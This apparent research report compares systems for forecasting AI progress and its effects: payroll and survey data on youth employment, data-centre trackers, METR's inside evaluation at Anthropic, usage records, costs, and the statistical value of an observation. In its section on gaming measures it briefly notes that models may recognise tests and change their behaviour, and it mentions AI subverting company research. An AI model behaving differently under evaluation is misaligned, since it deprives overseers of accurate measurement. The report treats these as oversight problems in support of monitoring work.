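Some of the disagreement comes from the sample. ADP's customers in the Stanford study are larger than average, include more manufacturers and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's large annual survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth of occupations trailed the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP data and 2.2 points in the survey. The survey estimate's 95% interval runs from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point advantage. The ADP figure is far outside that interval, so chance alone does not explain the difference.

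The two sources agree on professional, information and financial firms, where the gap is 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They conflict on schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Part of the conflict may come from the Census Bureau's revision of how it weights responses to match the population, because the survey's gap doubles to 4.7 points without weights. Young people may also be moving from ADP's customers to employers outside the sample, which would appear in ADP's data as lost jobs.

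A forecaster of office jobs can therefore put more trust in the payroll figures than a forecaster of total youth employment can.

Studies also define exposure differently. The Stanford researchers start from what a language model could do, while Statistics Canada also considers whether AI is likely to complement the worker. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) first look for firms that have adopted AI, rather than using exposure scores. They identify adopters by job advertisements for people to integrate generative AI. In résumé data on 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms, junior employment at adopters then falls sharply relative to other firms, mostly through slower hiring. This method comes closer to measuring use, but firms choose whether to adopt. A company that already planned to employ fewer junior staff may be more likely to buy AI, which would make AI look like the cause of the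 decline.

*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms' employment rose after they adopted AI, but its data come from before generative AI.

The choice of starting date matters at least as much. During the pandemic, American employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic rise by the time ChatGPT appeared, so an analyst who measured from the peak would attribute 30 points to AI when at most 17 came afterwards. The Bank of Canada finds that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed Canadian occupations has risen since 2019, mostly because people without work take longer to find it. The early part of that increase needs another explanation, because it began three years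 before ChatGPT.

Interest rates are the most common alternative explanation, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. In the Stanford check, exposure to AI and sensitivity to interest rates are negatively correlated, because jobs such as construction suffer from high rates and have little to do with AI. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss an effect on office jobs. Rates have fallen from their peak while the gap has kept growing, which counts against them as the main cause. For Canada, Mehdi and Frenette say they cannot separate the effects of AI from those of labour market adjustments after the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

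### What a monthly survey can detect

Official surveys represent the whole country better than payroll records do because statisticians design their samples for that purpose, but they include few people in any narrow group.

| Source | Sample | Frequency | Usual delay | Weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (US) | About 60,000 households | Monthly | Days after the month ends | Few young people in each occupation |
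| American Community Survey (US) | About 3.5 million addresses a year | Yearly | About nine months after the year ends | Late |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (US) | About 1.2 million firms, a sixth of them at a time | Every two weeks | Weeks | Nothing on workers' ages or occupations |
| ADP payroll records | 3.5 to 5 million employees | Monthly | About six weeks | Unrepresentative |

The Current Population Survey produces the American unemployment rate. To see how large an effect it could detect, treat its respondents as a simple random sample. Suppose it contains about 4,000 employed people aged 22 to 25, half of them in exposed jobs. Comparing the two halves at two dates involves four counts of 2,000 people. The smallest effect that the survey would detect four times in five, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is about

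2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄) = 2.8 × √(4/2,000) ≈ 12.5%.

If the gap had grown steadily to the 19% in the ADP data, it would have taken 28 months, until about March 2025, to reach this size. If the national gap is only a sixth as large, as the 2022–2024 comparison suggests, the survey would still not detect it. The sample is far too small to track single occupations. With 50 young software developers in the sample, their employment would have to fall by more than half between two months before the change was clear.

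Averaging a year of surveys cuts the error by roughly half, rather than by the factor of 3.5 expected from independent samples, because the Census Bureau interviews the same households up to eight times. The threshold is still above 6%, and the average describes conditions half a year ago. The annual survey is larger but slower. In August 2026, the newest edition available to Brynjolfsson and colleagues was for 2024.

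The same formula puts the threshold for the payroll data below 2%, which is misleadingly low. The records cover millions of people, but the interval in the first row of the table of checks is 14 points wide because there are only about 600 occupations and their employment changes for many reasons besides AI. Adding more workers would hardly narrow the interval.

### Asking firms about AI

The Census Bureau has asked American firms every two weeks since 2023 whether they use AI, which makes its survey one of the fastest official measures of adoption. Late in 2025 the bureau broadened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any part of the business, and the reported share of firms using AI rose by more than half. A forecaster who joined the two series would mistake the effect of the new wording for a surge in adoption.

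Genre and Parpais describe a survey of about 7,000 French firms conducted between late February and early April 2026. Among firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, ranging from 64% of the smallest to over 80% of those with at least 500 employees. The central bank published these figures in its September–October bulletin, about five months after the survey closed.

Firms are less reliable about how AI affects jobs. The French firms expect a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. But across twelve euro-area countries, the Banque de France (2026) finds that manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. Both expectations may be right, since successful firms can adopt AI and grow while needing fewer people per unit of output. According to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, Statistics Canada found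 that almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment.

### Making firms report job changes

In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled because of it. Since March 2025, New York State has asked larger employers whether automation was a cause on the notice they were already required to file before a mass layoff. In the first months, no company that filed said yes.

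Firms' answers about whether AI caused job cuts depend on what they stand to gain. A company may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because of AI rather than weak sales. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, notes that the first redundancies attributed to AI are concentrated in finance and computing, and its French text adds that AI is sometimes a pretext. On an official form that might attract regulators or unions, a company has an incentive not to cite AI.

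Layoff counts would also miss most of AI's effect on employment if AI mainly reduces hiring. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the Canadian youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. The Senate bill's count of unfilled posts would address this, but it would leave out posts that firms never planned.

Forecasters would probably gain more from better records of who works where. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal source as frequent data on every worker, including age and occupation. Sweden's registers show that a country can cover its whole workforce. American employers send their states each worker's wages every quarter, but these reports mostly omit occupation. Adding a job title would take firms some effort, but it would let economists estimate AI's effect on employment without relying on managers to explain their own decisions.

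### Using employment data in a forecast

Employment data don't help forecast AI's capabilities. At its recent rate of growth, the longest time horizon increased about eightfold over the 11 months in which the Stanford gap widened from 15% to 19%. The data also arrive late, with the first Stanford estimate appearing 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Economists still dispute how much of the gap AI caused.

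Employment data are useful for testing forecasts of how quickly AI will change work. In 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If the employment gap between young workers and their peers kept widening by four points every 11 months, it would reach 50% in about seven more years, in 2033. To get there by mid-2030, it would have to widen nearly twice as fast from now on. The comparison is loose, because the gap is a relative measure and AI may not be its only cause. Anyone can check the pace on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which publishes updated results every month. The underlying payroll records are private, and ADP, which also helps fund the lab, may review the research to protect confidential information.

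Comparing occupations may be more useful than tracking total employment. If the decline stays concentrated where people hand whole tasks to AI, usage records could indicate which jobs are likely to be affected next, and hiring data could confirm it some months later. INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, reports an early case in computer programming, where employment has turned down over the past two years in both France and the United States while the value of the industry's output has kept rising.

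## The observatories compared by coverage, lead time, cost and access

The best observing system for forecasting AI depends on the question. A list of data centres helps forecast the size of next year's largest training run, and payroll records help forecast how many young people will find office jobs. The table compares the six systems on coverage, lead time, cost and access. A negative lead time means the data arrive after the change.

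| System | Coverage | Lead time | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: Epoch AI's data centre hub and chip sales estimates | 46% of AI compute by site; most of it by sales | 1–3 years for new sites; a few months for sales | $2.74 million grant for the hub in 2026 | Anyone, free |
| Test results: METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index | Released models, mainly on tasks a computer can mark | Negative for capability, by weeks or months; positive for jobs | METR spent $8.2 million on all its work in 2024 | Scores public; METR's tasks secret |
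| Inside access: METR at Anthropic | One company, on well-specified tasks | Months ahead of public models | About 28 person-weeks | Main conclusions public; most key evidence redacted |
| Usage records: Anthropic and OpenAI | Each provider's own customers, with gaps in business use | Unproven; data at least about four weeks old when published | By-product of the service | Summaries that the provider chooses to publish |
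| Incident reports: public databases and legal duties | Events that journalists notice or the law names | Negative, except for repeats of known events | Falls on companies, regulators and small non-profits | Databases public; legal reports confidential |
| Employment data: payrolls and official surveys | Up to 5 million US employees at ADP's customers; all workers in Sweden | Negative, by months or years | By-product of payrolls and general surveys | Results public; individual records private |

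### Entries open to dispute

The 46% coverage figure understates how much the hub reveals about future models. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the hub mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so part of the missing compute is older equipment that is unlikely to train the next leading models. The figure is also uncertain because Epoch AI calculates it from its own estimate of chip sales. If that estimate is too low, the coverage figure is too high.

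The one-to-three-year lead time applies to a site's capacity, not to its tenants or what they will train there. Every early projection that the hub got wrong was too optimistic, so its effective lead time is somewhat shorter than the dates imply.

Inside access covers only one of several companies, Anthropic. This is less of a problem for forecasting the strongest model at some date, because the companies at the front matter most and Anthropic is one of them. It is weak coverage for forecasting the whole industry. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

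METR published its assessment a week after finishing the work, so the assessment kept nearly all of its lead over public data. Yearly assessments would lose much of that lead. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled within the year before the assessment, so a forecaster with the previous year's figure would have been badly out of date.

Usage records are unproven as a leading indicator of economic effects, though Anthropic calls them one and would probably object to "unproven". Its claim is plausible because people hand tasks to AI before employers change their hiring plans, but nobody has yet shown that a change in usage predicted a later change in jobs that other data had missed. Incident reports are an exception because attackers repeat what works, as Japan's count of data breaches showed several weeks before the British government's warning.

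### What the observing costs

The best cost figures are for compute. Epoch AI lists a $2.74 million grant in March 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for its public data centre tracker. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that price, the 15.1 gigawatts on its list cost about $574 billion, so the grant is about $5 for every million dollars of data centres tracked.

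The cost of testing is harder to isolate because the same organisations do several kinds of work. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's tax filings, lists revenue of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million for 2024. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative, raised about $38 million for tests of dangerous capabilities, with about $17 million of it intended for METR's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Epoch AI, which also maintains a capabilities index, raised more than $10 million in 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026). In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave it another $22.7 million for general support.

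For inside access, the best guide is staff time. Bot Mutiny puts METR's effort at about two and a half people for 11 weeks. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would take

2.5 × 11 × 4 × 4 = 440 person-weeks,

or about 8.5 person-years. At an illustrative $400,000 per person per year, this costs $3.4 million. An assessment of research acceleration at four companies would then cost about as much as the grant for the data centre hub. This leaves out the time of the companies' own staff, who would have to prepare data and answer questions.

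Usage records cost little to collect because the provider already holds them. If classifying a conversation costs an illustrative one cent, a sample of a million costs $10,000 per edition. Most of the expense is probably paying people to write the questions, check the classifier and protect users' privacy. Firms already keep payroll records to pay their staff, and official labour surveys serve many purposes besides AI, so assigning part of their budgets to AI would be arbitrary. Where the law requires companies to report incidents, those companies bear much of the cost.

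A weather satellite programme costs far more. According to the Congressional Research Service, NOAA's next geostationary satellites, GeoXO, were to be its largest procurement ever, at $19.6 billion, and to make observations until 2055. The programme was later cut from six satellites to four, according to the House Science Committee, and Legis1 puts the new total at $11.9 billion. That is about $330 million a year, or 40 times what METR spent in 2024, if spread evenly from 2019, when NOAA began to define its requirements, to 2055.

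NOAA has to build and launch its instruments, while AI observatories mostly use data from sources that others own, such as commercial satellites, company logs and payroll systems. The comparison with NOAA therefore does not show that AI observatories are underfunded. Using other people's data keeps their costs low, but it also means that more funding alone cannot get them the missing data.

### When an observation is worth having

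An observation improves a forecast most when it concerns what the forecaster is most uncertain about. The rule that weather centres use to combine a first guess with a measurement gives the size of the improvement.

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of some quantity has variance V, which is the square of its typical error. A new observation of the same quantity has error variance R. The forecaster moves the estimate towards the observation by the weight w = V/(V + R). The old error then counts for 1 − w and the observation's error for w, so the new variance is

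(1 − w)²V + w²R = VR/(V + R).

For the thermometer in the weather example, V is 4 and R is 1, so the formula gives 0.8. The typical error is the square root of that, about 0.9 degrees.

A measurement with error variance R reduces the forecaster's variance V by V²/(V + R). The reduction cannot exceed V, so even a perfect measurement helps little if the forecaster already knew the answer fairly well.

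In this example, which uses invented numbers, a forecaster wants to predict how much AI capability will grow over the next year. Growth comes from compute and better software, and the forecaster measures both in natural logarithms so that their product becomes a sum. The variance is 0.04 for compute and 0.36 for software, so if the two are independent, the total variance is 0.40.

A precise compute tracker has an error variance of 0.02, and a rough inside view of software progress has an error variance of 0.36, 18 times as large. The table's last column gives the factor above or below the central forecast within which growth would fall with 95% probability, if errors follow a bell curve.

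| Data the forecaster adds | Compute variance | Software variance | Total | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Factor of 3.5 |
| Precise compute tracker | 0.013 | 0.36 | 0.373 | Factor of 3.3 |
| Rough inside view | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.22 | Factor of 2.5 |
| Both | 0.013 | 0.18 | 0.193 | Factor of 2.4 |

The rough inside view helps nearly seven times as much as the precise tracker. Even a perfect tracker would help less than the inside view, because it would leave all 0.36 of the software variance. The inside view would help as little as the tracker only if its error variance reached 4.5, more than 12 times the uncertainty it is meant to reduce.

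Actual values of R can be estimated from published error ranges. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, which implies an error variance of about 0.07 for one site. These errors partly cancel when sites are added together. For time horizons, METR's 95% intervals imply an error variance of about 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.23 for Claude Mythos Preview five months later. Test results are therefore becoming less informative as models improve, which is consistent with Kinniment and colleagues' conclusion that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

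A useful observation should also change people's minds. In the formula, the average squared change in the estimate is V²/(V + R), the same as the fall in variance. With the invented numbers, an inside view would typically move the forecast up or down by a factor of about 1.5, and the compute tracker by less than 1.2. Mowshowitz writes that METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to expect rapid progress sooner. That shift is a sign of value only if readers gave the report the right weight, and we can judge that from the next year of results.

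### Longer horizons and other questions

For three-year forecasts, the ranking depends on whether software progress continues at this year's pace. If compute grows at a steady but uncertain yearly rate, the error from misjudging that rate is three times as large after three years as after one, so its variance rises ninefold, from 0.04 to 0.36. Construction sites still provide some information about year three, but plans slip, so the tracker's error variance rises to 0.09, a figure invented for illustration. With that error, the tracker cuts the compute variance from 0.36 to 0.072.

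If software progress in each year is unrelated to the year before, the variances of the three years add up to 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. An inside view today informs only the first year and cuts the total to 0.90. If this year's rate instead holds for all three years, the software variance is nine times that of a single year, or 3.24. The error variance of the inside view also grows ninefold, so the inside view cuts the total to 1.62.

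| Assumption about software | No new data | Compute tracker | One inside view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's progress is unrelated to the last | 1.44 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| This year's rate lasts | 3.60 | 3.31 | 1.98 |

The compute tracker is the better choice if Anthropic's current acceleration is brief, and inside access is much better if it lasts. A burst of hiring or one lucky idea would fit a brief acceleration. Acceleration that comes from AI doing more of the research would probably last longer, and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's. The case for using inside access to make long-range forecasts depends heavily on that guess. Another assessment a year later would test it better than a more precise version of this year's.

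The order reverses again for a question about jobs. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how far employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI will fall behind that of their peers next year. Most of the uncertainty is about how many firms will adopt AI and how employers will respond. Model capabilities matter less over one year, because many firms have yet to use the capabilities that already exist. The numbers are again invented.

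| Unknown | Variance | Best source | Error variance of the source | Total after using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the models | 0.02 | Inside view | 0.36 | 0.399 |
| Adoption by firms | 0.10 | Usage records | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Employers' response | 0.28 | Hiring and payroll data | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Without any new data the total is 0.40. Even a perfect inside view would remove only 0.02 of that, so it is almost useless here. Over ten years, capability would matter more, since models might by then do whole jobs that they cannot do now.

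The formula assumes that an observation is an unbiased measurement of the quantity the forecaster wants. A payroll sample that differs from the national workforce, or a test score that overstates performance on real work, breaks this assumption. Forecasters can allow for the mismatch by raising R, but they have to guess by how much. Choosing V also requires judgement. Erdil and Kokotajlo would give software progress different variances, and therefore disagree about how much an inside view is worth.

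### Sources that overlap and sources that combine

A second source adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the one-year example, a rough inside view cuts the software variance from 0.36 to 0.18. A second, equally rough view with unrelated errors would cut it to 0.12. If the two views' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the variance would fall only to 0.17, and the second view would hardly be worth the extra cost.

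Several pairs in the table overlap in this way. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index follow the same models, and both rely heavily on coding. METR's assessment of Anthropic used Anthropic's own test results, so its agreement with the company's earlier estimate is weaker evidence than agreement between two sets of tests would be. Overlap does help when one source disappears, because the other can partly replace it, as the weather experiments showed.

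Some sources are much more valuable together. Incident counts need usage totals, and the capital share of research spending needs chip prices. Chan and colleagues give an example about oversight. Greater use of AI in a company's important research decisions could be harmless on its own, and so could a small rise in defects in AI-written work. If both happen together, the company may be losing control of its research.

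The cheapest useful combination may be test scores and compute estimates, which together measure software progress, the largest uncertainty in the one-year example. Chan and colleagues define compute efficiency as the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score. If last year's models needed 10²⁶ operations to reach a score and this year's need half that, efficiency has doubled. Much of the work is calculation on existing data, though companies may have to run some extra tests or train smaller models for comparison. Outsiders can calculate efficiency only for models whose training compute they can estimate, and companies now disclose less about training compute. A company could, however, supply the ratio between the two years without revealing either compute figure.

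Combining data sets requires common labels. To compare an occupation's AI use with its employment, a researcher needs both data sets to classify occupations in the same way. Data on models similarly need a shared list of versions, with the dates when staff and customers got access to each. Such a list would cost almost nothing to keep and would let forecasters place test scores, usage and incidents on one timeline.

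### Gaming the measures

Companies have a reason to influence a measure once it affects a decision. Sarma and colleagues want governments to set explicit triggers for revising their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. Triggers would make forecasts more useful to officials. But if crossing one brought new rules, a company would benefit from reporting 49%, and it could probably define "doing research" in a way that produced that figure.

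A company may want to appear ahead when it is looking for investors and behind when it is close to a safety threshold. Anthropic was in both positions in the autumn of 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares and its own estimate of the speed-up from AI was just below its threshold of two.

Selective reporting is harder to detect than a false number. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong test results and perhaps leave out weak ones. Suppose a company makes five equally rough estimates of its software progress, each with an error variance of 0.36. Averaging all five would cut a forecaster's variance from 0.36 to 0.06. If the company publishes only the highest and the forecaster takes it for an ordinary estimate, the average squared error is about 0.25. The forecaster still does better than with no data, but unknowingly loses more than a third of the gain expected from an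 ordinary estimate. Having the company report every estimate on a fixed schedule removes most of this problem.

Measures also differ in how hard they are to fake. Hiding a large data centre would mean concealing cooling equipment and a substation from satellites, and building a decoy would cost billions. A manager can change the results of a staff survey by rewording a question. The share of research that AI performs is harder to fake than a survey but easier than a data centre, since company logs are hard to rewrite but easy to reclassify. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, and until evaluators agree, a company can choose its own definition.

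For benchmarks, Sarma and colleagues suggest new questions every month, computer-generated tests created at the moment of use, and secret test sets with strict limits on access. These measures make it harder to train a model on the answers, but they don't prevent models from recognising a test and changing their behaviour. This form of gaming may happen without any decision by the company.

### What shared data can give away

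Data that help outside forecasters also help competitors. If METR shows that AI has doubled the pace of research at one company, rivals learn that the approach works and is worth more investment. METR reports that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what the company wanted to protect. Public research on chips and benchmarks poses a milder form of the same risk, and Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may help advance AI.

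Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. They suggest starting with capital share, how compute is divided between uses, the use of AI in important decisions, and incidents in which AI subverts the work. A total protects companies less when there are fewer of them. If three companies spend $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion on research compute and the government publishes the $12 billion total, the largest can subtract its own spending and learn that its rivals together spend $6 billion, but not how much each spends. With only two companies, each could work out the other's exact figure.

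Publishing growth rates instead of amounts would reveal less, and so would delaying publication. A delay does little harm to forecasts while progress is steady, because forecasters can extend the old figure to the present. It does the most harm just after the pace changes, when they most need the data.

Evaluators can also leak secrets unintentionally. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models through METR's account and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

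The risk of theft grows as an evaluator gains access to more companies. METR now has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a thief who broke into METR might reach secrets from both companies. Evaluators can reduce this risk by leaving raw data on each company's systems and taking away only results, but their access then depends even more on the company's cooperation.

### Whose permission the data need

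Counting data centres from satellite images and permits requires little cooperation from AI companies, but Epoch AI's count depends largely on one funder. Coefficient Giving gave about 96% of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. Epoch AI also does paid work for companies it studies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It seeks full editorial independence over what it publishes from its paid work, and discloses the arrangements.

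METR runs on donations but relies on AI companies for access to their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would generally have to withdraw from an audit.

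The criticism was aimed at Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and it is strong there because a supervisor can force a bank to change. But an evaluator who can only measure and publish is still useful to forecasters. METR has publicly challenged parts of two of Anthropic's risk reports, most recently in its review of the August report, which is some evidence of independence. Lack of staff and the company's power to end access remain serious problems for forecasting, because either could make the series irregular.

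If a company ended an evaluator's access, forecasters would lose the estimate but could still learn something from the decision. To use invented numbers, if a company ends access in 10% of ordinary years and in 50% of years when its research is accelerating dangerously, a withdrawal would multiply the odds of dangerous acceleration by five. This only works if access is normal enough that ending it stands out, so forecasters would learn much less from the lack of access at a company that has never let an evaluator in.

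Companies hesitate to share such data on their own. Sarma and colleagues describe a collective action problem, in which each company fears that its figures will help competitors or attract regulators. They suggest that the industry agree on common measurements, either through voluntary commitments or with the government as an intermediary. A common rule would keep any company from having to disclose information that its rivals withhold, but the companies could still all withdraw together.

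A data series is safer under public ownership, but it can still be cut. In April 2025 the White House budget office told NOAA in an internal document to cancel major GeoXO instruments immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service. The restructured programme lost three of its five planned instruments, including the lightning mapper. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Science Committee have since asked Congress's auditors to review NOAA's satellite programmes regularly. By contrast, if Anthropic ended METR's access, no law would require it to explain the decision or restore that access.
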